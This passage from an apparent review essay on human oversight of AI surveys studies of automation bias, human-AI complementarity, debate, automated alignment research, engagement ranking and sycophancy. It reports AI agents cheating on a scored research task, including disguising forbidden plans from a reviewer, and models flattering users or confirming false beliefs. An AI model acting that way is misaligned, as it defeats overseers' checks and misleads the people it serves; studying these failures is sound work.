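Here *y* is 1 if the model answers a question correctly and 0 if it doesn't, *b* is the probability people assign to the model answering correctly, and α measures how bad it is to trust a wrong answer relative to passing up a right one. With α = 1, a person should use the model whenever they think it is more likely right than wrong. With α = 99, they should use it only when they are at least 99% sure it is right. GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models at α = 1 and the worst at α = 99.

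The reversal at high stakes is small. When α is 99, the score (rescaled to run from 0 to 1) almost entirely measures how much people doubt the model on questions it gets wrong. It was 0.379 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for Alpaca, a small and much weaker model. So for both models, and for the six in between, people gave the model a little over a 60% chance of being right on questions it got wrong. Vafa and colleagues also used BERT to predict these beliefs instead of asking people about each model. The evidence that GPT-4 misled people more than weaker models did is therefore thin, but there is stronger evidence that people expected every model to succeed where it failed.

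A checker with such expectations will look hardest at the wrong answers. The next question is how much people catch when they do look.

### Different mistakes

People and an AI system are complementary when they judge better together than either does alone, which requires each to get some things right that the other gets wrong. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens on 3,957 questions of the kind that arise in overseeing AI. One set, for example, is about whether an assistant's message is deceptive, and another is about whether a household robot should carry out or refuse a task.

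The researchers collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people. For each question, three people answered without help and three answered with each of two forms of help from a model. The most common answer in each group of three counted as the human answer. Without help, the human answer was right on 62.5% of questions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, was right on 65.3%.

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
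|---|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% | 62.5% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

Imagine a perfect chooser that sees both answers to each question and always picks a right one if there is one. It gets everything that the model gets right, plus the questions that only people get right:

$$65.3\% + 12.7\% = 78.0\%$$

Adding 15.5% to the people's score of 62.5% gives the same figure, 78.0%. No method that only picks between the two answers can score higher, because both answers are wrong on the remaining 22.0% of questions.

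People and the model often failed on the same questions. If their mistakes had been unrelated, both would have been wrong on 37.5% × 34.7%, or about 13% of questions, and the perfect chooser would have reached 87%. The mistakes of two models overlap even more. On the questions the researchers set aside for testing, a perfect chooser between Sonnet and Google's Gemini 3 Flash would score 74.9%, while one between people and a model would score 78.1% or 79.1%, depending on the model. Pairing either model with people would therefore help more than pairing it with the other model, even though people were slightly less accurate than both.

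People contributed most on certain kinds of question. When the robot's task named specific objects and actions, people correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that people accepted. People were overcautious on safe tasks, refusing 15 that Sonnet correctly accepted. In another set of questions, a trading agent reported to its manager after receiving insider tips. Sonnet wrongly called 31 reports deceptive that people correctly judged honest, but it caught all four deceptive reports that people missed.

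These percentages don't apply to ordinary work. The researchers looked for tests that were hard for models and left out any on which a screening model scored 70% or more, so Sonnet's 65.3% partly reflects their choice of questions. Where a model is right 98% of the time, a checker can correct at most 2% of its answers and has many more chances to make a correct one wrong. A vote of three also overstates the accuracy of the single checker that most companies would pay for. On questions about different cultures, the vote was right 71% of the time and individuals 60%.

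### What happened when a model helped

To improve on 62.5%, Shi and colleagues tried giving the checkers two forms of AI help. In one, Sonnet suggested up to three answers with a short reason for each. The researchers shuffled the suggestions and hid the model's confidence in each, so that people wouldn't simply choose the one with the highest confidence. In the other, Gemini split the question into smaller ones, answered those it had high confidence in, and left the rest to the person.

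With Sonnet's suggestions, people's overall accuracy hardly changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%, because gains on some questions offset losses on others. Accuracy rose by 7.3 points on the questions Sonnet got right, but fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on those it got wrong. Gemini's help had a similar effect. Accuracy rose by 11.5 points where Gemini was right and fell from 36.2% to 21.8% where it was wrong.

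For oversight, the fall in people's accuracy on questions Sonnet got wrong matters more than the rise on questions it got right, because a company that already has the model's answer gains nothing from a person who repeats it. Sonnet was wrong on 34.7% of questions, and people who had its help answered 20.6% of those correctly. That means people were right and Sonnet wrong on only 7.1% of all questions, compared with 12.7% before. Someone who always picked the correct answer when either the person or Sonnet had it would score 72.4%, down from 78.0%. A company that tracked only its checkers' overall accuracy would miss nearly all of this decline.

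The correct answer was often on the screen. When the suggestion Sonnet ranked first was wrong but another was right, people who picked one of the suggestions chose the right one 11% of the time on the deception questions and 16% of the time on questions about which of two replies a user had preferred, well below the 50% expected from a coin toss. The order was random and the ranking was hidden, so people can't have been following the model's confidence. More likely, the wrong suggestion came with the more convincing reason.

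In one of the insider-trading cases, the agent told its manager that it had received a tip and taken it into account. The answer key counts this report as honest, and all three people who worked without help agreed. Sonnet's panel argued that the agent was obscuring the real basis for the trade. All three people who saw the panel's argument called the report deceptive, though they were less confident on average than those who had worked alone. They followed the argument despite their doubts, so a legal duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias may achieve little in such a case.

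Splitting up the question didn't protect people either. On the culture questions, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the answers to the smaller questions, so people mostly reviewed its work. In one case, people had to choose the better of two replies. The smaller questions and their answers nearly all pointed to the same reply, and people chose it. On a puzzle about a Danish film director, Gemini's final answer was correct, but people saw only its intermediate steps. Each of the three people started from a different fact that Gemini had filled in, and they arrived at three different wrong directors.

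The researchers stress that their comparisons between helped and unhelped people are observational. They ran each condition as a separate study in July and August 2026 and have no record that participants were randomly assigned, so people who signed up for one study may have differed from those in another. They also don't know which participants looked things up online. This matters for a set of factual questions on which Sonnet's suggestions lowered accuracy by 26 points, because Sonnet could not search the web.

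Still, a difference between the groups would not easily produce this pattern, because less able people should do worse on all kinds of question, and these people did better when the model was right. Deference to the model explains both that improvement and the worse results when the model was wrong. The size of the effect is less certain, especially because it varied so much between tasks. Both forms of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about when it is right to treat groups of people differently.

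Other kinds of AI help may preserve more of the checker's own judgement. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work by Rishub Jain, who also led their project, in which people relied on AI more sensibly when they saw the evidence it had found but not its verdict. They also suggest asking for the person's view before showing the AI's answer, which keeps a record of what the person first thought. However, Glickman and Sharot's face experiment suggests this may not stop people's judgements from shifting towards the AI's.

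### Choosing automatically between the two answers

If help makes people's judgement worse, a company could have them work without it and use a program, called a router, to choose between their answer and the model's. The router is more accurate than the model alone only if, in the cases where it chooses the human answer, the person is right and the model wrong more often than the reverse.

The routers that Shi and colleagues tried mostly relied on confidence. One took whichever answer was given with more confidence, and others learned a rule from training questions. The researchers tested 260 combinations of data set, confidence measure, adjustment and source of answers. Even when they picked the rule that did best on the test questions for each combination, the average result was 0.3 points below that of using the better source alone. Comparing Sonnet's confidence with that of people working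 without help gave one of the better results, raising accuracy across all the test questions from 67.0% to 67.9%. A perfect router would have reached 79.1%.

Confidence was too weak a signal. Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one about 73% of the time, where chance would be 50%. For people, agreement among the three raters was higher for the right answer only 64% of the time. The model's most dangerous mistakes were also often its most confident. On the unsafe robot tasks, Sonnet sometimes gave the same wrong answer in all five attempts while all three people correctly refused. The router broke such ties in favour of the model and so lost 39 correct refusals.

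A router could also send people questions on the subjects they are good at. The researchers wrote such rules from an earlier study and had a language model apply them, but the result was no better on average than using the model alone. The patterns from the earlier study did not hold for the new questions. A company would probably have to measure its own checkers on its own tasks, and do so again whenever it changed the model.

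### The wider record of people working with AI

Shi and colleagues' results come from a single project, but many other studies have examined people and AI working together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled over 100 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the AI on their own, and to hurt when the AI was better.

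Most of those experiments used older systems. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. They measured effects with Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. People with AI did better than people without it by *g* = 0.53, so the average person with AI outscored about 70% of those without. But where researchers had also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, by *g* = 0.35. The earlier figure was 0.23, so newer models have not obviously solved the problem.

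Only 171 of the 1,955 results come with a test of the AI alone. The rest can show that AI helps people but not whether people help the AI, which is what matters for oversight. The two groups of studies may also differ in other ways. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage, so some errors probably got through.

They found that people gained more from AI that explained its answers, but this doesn't by itself show that explanations help people catch errors. A persuasive explanation can also raise people's scores by making them agree with a system that is usually right. Telling the two effects apart requires looking separately at the cases where the AI is wrong, as Shi and colleagues did.

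People and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation across studies, but it fits the robot example. A person who decides how to handle unsafe requests while the model handles the rest is likely to contribute more than one who reviews every decision the model has already made.

### Two AI systems that argue

A person who hears only one side of an argument has to find its weaknesses alone. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for different answers before a human judge, which gives each system a reason to expose the other's errors. They hoped the judge could recognise a flaw once it was pointed out, even one the judge could never have found alone.

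The best-known test is *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) by Akbir Khan and colleagues. Judges answered questions about a story that only the debaters could read. Debaters could quote the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. Human judges reached 88% accuracy after a debate, compared with 60% with no help. With language models as judges, accuracy rose from 48% to 76%. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. Wen and colleagues saw the opposite when training made a single model more persuasive and no opponent argued against it.

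This set-up suits debate unusually well because the judge lacks information that the debaters have, and verified quotations pass some of it on. In their review, Shi and colleagues conclude that debate helps mainly when the debaters have information that the judge lacks. Someone who checks an agent's plan, however, often has all the same documents as the agent and lacks only the time or skill to see what is wrong with the plan.

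Debaters' replies to each other also seem to matter. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that people did no better on hard reading questions when they saw one argument for each of two answers, without replies. Sonnet's suggestions in Shi and colleagues' study were similar. They often included a case for the right answer, but nothing in the panel rebutted the case for the wrong one.

More recent work tests judges on subjects where they already hold opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Salman Rahman and colleagues had people judge claims about COVID-19 and climate change with help from either two debating AI systems or a single AI adviser. Debate improved accuracy by about 10 percentage points. The gain was much larger for people with mainstream beliefs than for sceptics, which suggests that judges' prior beliefs still limit how much a good argument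 can help. The study could measure accuracy because the claims were factual and had accepted answers, but moral questions on which people disagree have no such answers to check judgements against.

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) doubt that debate in its present form can handle the hardest checking task, deciding whether a new AI system is safe. Debate works by narrowing a dispute to one small point that a judge can settle. But some of these points are themselves matters of judgement on which experts disagree, such as how far results from a deliberately flawed test model apply to a real one. The judge must then combine many uncertain findings that may all be wrong for the same reason, and existing forms of debate offer no good way to do that.

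### Handing correction to AI systems

These doubts matter because AI companies increasingly want AI systems to do the research used to correct other AI systems. People would then have to check the corrections too. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that such research could lead everyone to believe that a dangerous system is safe, even if the AI systems doing it are not trying to deceive anyone.

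The argument starts from tasks that have no clear test of success and that people misjudge in systematic ways. Alignment research includes many such tasks. Researchers can't safely give a very capable system the chance to do serious harm, so they study substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and judge what the results imply. If people train AI systems on flawed judgements of such work, the systems will learn to produce work with flaws that people don't notice. In many sciences, later experiments expose such errors, as they eventually did with the ether that physicists once thought carried light. With a dangerous AI system, people might discover the error only after its release.

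Human researchers also make errors that go undetected, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems' errors to be harder to find, for several reasons. Training selects for work that reviewers approve of. AI systems can produce more research than anyone can read carefully, and may in time use arguments that no person can follow. They may also make kinds of mistakes that people don't expect. For example, an agent that writes a test of whether a model is scheming might name the file "scheming_test.py", and the model could read the name and learn that it is being tested.

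They also worry that many studies could share the same mistake. Say ten studies each conclude that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If the 20% comes from a single assumption that all ten rely on, the chance is still 20%. Copies of one AI system are especially likely to share assumptions because they have the same training. The overlap between Sonnet's and Gemini's mistakes suggests that even models from different companies are less independent of each other than they are of people.

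Bowkis and colleagues present an argument rather than an experiment, and Shi and colleagues' data complicate one part of it. Mistakes that no person would make are sometimes easy for people to spot. People working alone caught many of Sonnet's errors because they didn't make the same errors themselves, but they lost much of this advantage after reading the model's reasons. Unfamiliar mistakes may therefore be most dangerous when reviewers start by reading the AI system's own account of its work, which is how people normally review research.

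### Automated researchers with a score to improve

A few months later, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reported much better results on a narrower problem. The researchers, from Anthropic and the University of California, Berkeley, had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten faults in small models, including sycophancy, deception and hiding uncertainty. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, saw the model's score and tried again.

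The score combined three to five public tests of the fault. For each test, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result a method had closed. They then took the geometric mean of these figures, which multiplies them together before taking a root, so that agents could not succeed by neglecting a test. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two tests and none on a third would score zero, even though its ordinary average would be 60%. The researchers also rejected methods that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

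According to Anthropic's summary of the work, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the result on another test the agents had never seen. The methods mostly still worked in simulated conversations of one to five turns designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. When the researchers had agents improve the score on only one test, the gains did not carry over.

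The agents also beat 28 human researchers. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, and the methods proposed by six people closed 20%. But the best automated method was only 20% ahead of the best human proposal. The contest was also uneven, because each person had up to eight hours to write down an idea and never saw how it scored, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. They see it as support for a division of labour in which people choose the tests, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find.

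This doesn't refute Bowkis and colleagues, whom Chen and colleagues cite, because the experiment leaves out the tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues. Tests that people had chosen in advance determined whether a method worked, but someone still had to judge that the sycophancy tests measure what is wrong with sycophancy. If that judgement is mistaken, an agent that improves the score quickly will only produce the wrong behaviour sooner. OpenAI's robot learned this kind of wrong behaviour when it held its hand in front of the camera.

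Claude also did most of the checking. One copy of Opus 4.8 read each method's code before it ran, and others searched the records afterwards for cheating. They confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. In the others, the agent had imitated the format of a test in its training data or tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the 39 attempts produced a method that the researchers reported as their best for any fault.

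Claude identified the 39 cases in the work of other copies of Claude, so the true number could be higher. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of them, because Opus 4.8 still tends to write down its intention to cheat. That optimism depends on the model's written reasoning accurately reflecting what it does, which earlier experiments with hints give reason to question. Having people review a sample of attempts without seeing Claude's verdicts would help show how many cases Claude missed.

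Chen and colleagues made the work easier for people to inspect. Before each run, the agent had to describe its method in a short paper, which it could not change once it knew the result. A monitor rejected the method if the code differed from the description. This kept the agent from inventing a neat explanation afterwards, as people and models often do when asked for their reasons.

In a further trial, agents built on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Opus 4.8, a stronger model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After 60 hours they had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. The trial is closer than the main experiment to what companies hope to do in future, but its evidence is weaker. The agents were improving their score on the same kind of simulated conversation that produced these figures, which cover only the ten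 faults.

The list of faults may be the more serious limit, since agents can't work on a problem that nobody has thought to test for. In a report on cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic acknowledges that its checks before release had not shown misalignment as serious as the incidents did. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise that can't be solved within the permitted bounds. Automated researchers could now train a model against that exercise, which was not possible before the incidents.

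## What systems in use show about feedback from users

A system's users far outnumber its testers and can run into faults that nobody thought to test for. In spring 2025, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A company can't interview that many people, so it learns mostly from what they click on, how long they stay, and whether they press the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under an answer.

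Users have more reason to judge a conversation carefully than paid raters, who judge strangers' conversations, because users have to live with the advice they get. But users usually give their verdict before they know how the advice worked out, and what people like at the time (their momentary preference) can differ from what they would endorse after thinking it over (their reflective preference).

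### The bowl of crisps

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) explains how people can spend hours on a website and regret it, even if the company wants only to please them. In the paper's example, a guest at a party eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps. A considerate host might refill the bowl when the guest was hoping that someone would take it away.

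In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a person watches a stream of items such as short videos. The person's reflective side gets an average value *v* from each video until it has had enough, and after each one it wants another with probability *q*. With each video, the person also gives up *W*, the value of whatever else they could be doing. The impulsive side wants one more with probability *p*, and whenever it does, the person keeps watching without deciding to. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the "moreishness" of the content.

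A visit then has two parts. First come the videos that the person is glad to watch, 1/(1 − *q*) of them on average. After that the person watches another *p*/(1 − *p*) on impulse and gets nothing from them. The average number of videos *T* and the average net benefit *S* are

$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad S = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

If *S* would be negative, the person foresees this and stays away. With *q* = 0.9, *v* = 1.5 and *W* = 1, more moreish content has these effects:

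| Moreishness *p* | Videos per visit | Net benefit to the person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 (stays away) | 0 |

A company that sees only the middle column will think its changes are working until the person suddenly stops coming. It can't avoid this mistake by tracking more closely how long people stay, because better videos can have the same effect on viewing. If *p* is zero and the person wants 14 videos on average instead of 10, they also watch 14, but their net benefit is 7 rather than 1.

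Moreish content isn't always bad, since what tempts people may also please them. If each video in the example is worth 1.5 + 0.4*p*, the net benefit rises from 5 to 6 as *p* goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls to zero at about *p* = 0.9. Viewing time rises throughout, so a company that tries to increase it benefits its users up to a point.

Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective side's preferences as the person's real ones. Behaviour can't justify that assumption, for the reasons Armstrong and Mindermann gave. Most people would accept it in the case of crisps, but it is more doubtful for someone who on reflection disapproves of every idle hour. The model also doesn't show how often real platforms serve their users badly, which has to be measured.

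### What Twitter's ranking picked out

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, studied the algorithm that Twitter, now called X, used to rank posts. It predicted how a user would engage with each post, for example by replying, reposting or lingering for at least two minutes.

In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 users, who installed a browser extension. It collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each user and hid them until later. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. This chronological feed reflects the user's decisions about whom to follow, so a difference between the feeds shows what the algorithm added. Users then read all the tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see tweets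 like it.

The tweets Twitter's algorithm chose expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread of the answers). They were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, both by 0.24. Users wanted the algorithm's tweets very slightly more overall, by 0.06, but they wanted its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed, by 0.18. In Twitter's own experiments, people had nevertheless spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it.

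These gaps in what users wanted are small, and for politics they are unfavorable to the algorithm. Engagement was therefore of some use as a guide to what people wanted, but it was a worse guide for politics, where the algorithm amplified anger most.

Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the ten tweets each user rated as most wanted. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed. But the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from leaving out tweets by the user's opponents, and hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same. People may therefore be more pleased with a feed that follows their stated wishes, but learn less from it about what the other side thinks. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half picked for engagement, so a feed drawn from more tweets might do better.

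Giving a quick answer about each of 20 tweets also involves little reflection. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. Because the study captured only one moment, it can't show whether such a feed has a lasting effect on people's attitudes. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram which found that the ranking had no significant effect on hostility between political camps over periods of up to three months.

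### The GPT-4o update

A chatbot can fit its answers to what a user likes much more closely than Twitter's algorithm could, because it writes each answer for that user, while the algorithm could only choose among tweets that people had already written. OpenAI learned this in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT. It withdrew the update and, a few days later, published a fuller account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

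OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The April update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used its memory of a user and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

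A new signal can do this even with a modest weight. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings would give them 0.5 and 0.8. On the main signal alone, training favours the frank answer. If the main signal counts for 70% and the ratings for 30%, the frank answer scores 0.49 + 0.15 = 0.64 and the flattering one 0.42 + 0.24 = 0.66, so training now favours flattery. (The numbers are invented, since OpenAI did not give its own.)

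The update generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests before launch, including tests of the model's behaviour. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares the results, users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but their concern was more with its tone and style. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the testers' concerns against the good test results and decided to launch the update.

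The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see from early use, including users' feedback, that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

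The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the fault. OpenAI says such tests measure thumbs ratings, among other things, and the update had trained the model to earn good ratings. The testers' vague unease was more useful because it didn't depend on whether users were pleased.

OpenAI's explanation is plausible but untested. The company called it an early assessment, and neither of its posts reports an experiment that removed only the thumbs signal. In the first post, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In the second, it promised to test models for sycophancy before launch and to hold back any model that behaves badly, even if its A/B tests look good.

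### How users rated conversations that could mislead them

After leading the 2023 study of sycophancy in Anthropic's training data, Mrinank Sharma worked with McCain and other colleagues to analyse 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week of December 2025 (*Who's in Charge?*, 2026). To protect users' privacy, language models read and classified the conversations, and the researchers worked from summaries.

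The researchers looked for exchanges that could weaken a person's judgement by leading them to believe false things, adopt the model's moral verdicts in place of their own, or act against their own values. In some conversations, Claude answered a user's story of persecution with words such as "CONFIRMED". In others, it declared that someone's partner was a narcissist, or wrote messages for a user to send to a love interest, with emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait.

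The worst cases were rare. The most common of these, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1% of those about software. These figures are rough. The researchers report that the classifying model came within one level of human judgements over 95% of the time, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

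Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of risk, conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

A second comparison, of transcripts showing that the harm had actually happened, suggests why. Users who had come to believe something false still gave more thumbs-up than average. Those who had acted against their own values or taken on judgements that were not theirs gave far fewer, and their conversations often contained signs of regret. For example, people who had sent a message that Claude wrote came back to say "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition. Users evidently gave lower ratings once they had noticed the harm, but someone who now believes in a plot against them has no reason to complain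 about the conversation that confirmed it.

Users may also give high ratings for more innocent reasons. A person who asks for a ready-made message may just be pleased to get one, and Sharma and colleagues point out that deferring to someone else's judgement is not always harmful, as when a patient follows a doctor's advice. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer, because they never saw one.

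The researchers tested this on a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They wrote 360 conversations likely to lead a model to take over the user's judgement, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write up to 32 replies to each, and used the reward model to pick the best. Claude took over the user's judgement about as often in those replies as in replies chosen without the reward model. Training on this reward model would not make the problem much worse, as training on raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might, but it wouldn't fix it either.

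### Advice that takes the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 language models take the user's side. They then ran three experiments, with 2,405 participants, to test how agreeable answers affect the people who read them.

Part of that measurement used 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole in which the forum had ruled that the writer was in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. In one example from KIOS's *AI's a suck up* (2026), a person had left rubbish in a park that had no bins, and a model excused this on the grounds that the person had done their best.

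The 51% needs careful interpretation because the forum had condemned every post. A model could therefore err only in the writer's favour, and one that judged at random would have scored about 50%. The models also had to reply with only a verdict, and the wording of the options can sway answers in that format. In a further set of 6,560 statements describing harmful or dishonest acts, the models endorsed the user's behaviour in 47% of the replies that took a clear side. But the typical model took a clear side in only about 1,400 of its replies, so it openly endorsed roughly one act in ten.

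The experiments give stronger evidence. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers had secretly instructed the model to treat the person's behaviour as either justified or unjustified. People whose model treated their behaviour as justified rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, in which people read a reply to an imagined conflict. Whether the reply's tone was warm or neutral made no difference to these judgements, and neither did telling people that a person had written it.

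People preferred the model that agreed with them. They rated its replies 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again, according to the preprint of the same paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). They also trusted it more. They described it as fair or objective about as often as people described the critical model that way, which suggests that many mistook the flattery for a neutral opinion. The computer scientist Ishtiaque Ahmed, who was not involved in the study, told KIOS that chatbots and social media both build "addictive, personalized feedback loops".

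However, the comparison is weakened by the critical model's instructions to treat the person's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The experiment therefore compared flattery with harsh criticism, and some of the difference may come from the criticism. A balanced adviser might have left people somewhere in between.

*맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026), a Korean blog post, describes a later experiment by Hall and Hart that also included an ordinary chatbot. In it, 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot that agreed with them, one that challenged them, or a popular chatbot with its usual settings. People enjoyed the agreeable one more and wanted to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies, and explained their thinking in more depth. The ordinary chatbot came out close to the agreeable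 one on both enjoyment and depth of thought.

Cheng and colleagues tested their 11 models between March and August 2025, so their rates may not hold for models released since. *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated*, an Associated Press report carried by ScienceAlert, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI answered questions about the study by pointing to recent work to reduce sycophancy. Reducing it may not be technically hard. Lee describes a simulation at Georgia Tech in which an instruction not to simply agree cut the number of answers that went along with a user's delusions by 73.8%. But a company's users may like its model less after such a change.

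### Rare harms and uncertain causes

Studies of systems in use can find harms that experiments would miss. At a rate of 0.076%, a sample of 800 ordinary conversations would more likely than not contain no severe case of false beliefs, whereas 1.5 million conversations contain about 1,100. These studies can also include real consequences. Cheng and colleagues asked participants how willing they were to apologise but didn't check whether they did, while some of the Claude users had already sent the message and lost the relationship.

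These studies can't isolate a cause. Sharma and colleagues found that risky conversations made up a growing share of the rated ones during 2025, with a sharp rise around June, soon after Anthropic released new models. The models may have become more sycophantic, or users may have begun to confide in them more. The mix of people who leave ratings may also have changed. Suppose 1,000 users each rate a conversation in one month, 500 of them to complain about a failed task, and 50 of the 1,000 conversations are risky. If a better model cuts the complaints to 100, only 600 conversations are rated, and 50 risky ones make up 8.3% of the total instead of 5%.

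An A/B test can separate these explanations because it gives different versions of a model to otherwise similar users. OpenAI ran one on real users before its update, but what it measured was a weakness. A company could instead ask the same users a week later whether they were glad they had sent the message, or still agreed with what the model told them. The *RLHS* experiment, in which raters saw a simulated outcome before judging, gives some reason to expect better answers from people who know how things turned out. But a week may not change the mind of a user who believes there is a plot against them, so in that case the company would have to check the model's replies themselves.

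## Whether AI systems should form concepts and reason as people do

Most of the remedies so far are ways to get better judgements from people. A developer could instead change the AI system so that it reasons or groups things as people do. The system might then be easier for people to teach and predict. But it might also pick up their mistakes, and people seldom catch mistakes they would have made themselves.

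### Measuring whether two minds group things alike

People can tell from a photo that a hairless Sphynx cat is a cat. According to Robbins in *AI's vision problem*, many AI vision systems would take it for an elephant because they often rely on surface texture.

Researchers study such differences by measuring representational similarity, which is how closely two minds or systems agree on which things are alike. They ask people how alike each pair of things is. They get the same ratings from a model, either by asking it or by comparing the activations that each thing produces, and then correlate the two sets. Three animals give three pairs, with ratings (invented here) from 0 to 1:

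| Pair | People | Model that relies on texture | Another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.95 |
| Dog and elephant | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.90 |
| Cat and elephant | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.85 |

Some raters give high numbers throughout and others low ones, so researchers often compare only the order of the pairs. Spearman's correlation does this:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here *n* is the number of pairs and *d* is the difference between a pair's ranks in the two lists. The texture model ranks the pairs in the reverse of people's order, so the three differences are 2, 0 and 2, and ρ = 1 − 48/24 = −1. The other model ranks them in the same order as people, so ρ = 1, even though its ratings are all much higher. With only three pairs, a random order would match perfectly one time in six. Real studies use far more pairs, and comparing 50 things gives 1,225.

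One set of ratings is still a simplification, because what people treat as alike depends on what they are doing. Robbins points out that someone packing a box puts a mug wherever it fits, but someone filling a cupboard puts it with the glasses.

### How a moral lesson spreads

Someone who teaches a household robot not to harm dogs probably expects it not to harm cats either, but the robot will extend the lesson to whatever it treats as similar to a dog. If it groups hairless cats with leather cushions, it may not apply the lesson to those cats.

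Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, worked out how much such differences matter. In a simple case, a system has had two lessons, both equally similar to a new action. One standard learning method then predicts that the new action has the value

$$\hat{y} = \frac{c\,(y_1 + y_2)}{1 + p}$$

where *y*₁ and *y*₂ are the values it learned, *c* is the similarity of the new action to each lesson, and *p* is the similarity of the lessons to each other. Say the robot has learned that kicking a dog and kicking a fox are each worth −10, and that *p* is 0.8. If it also puts *c* at 0.8 for kicking a cat, it predicts −16/1.8 = −8.9. If it puts *c* at 0.1, it predicts −1.1 and has little reason not to kick the cat.

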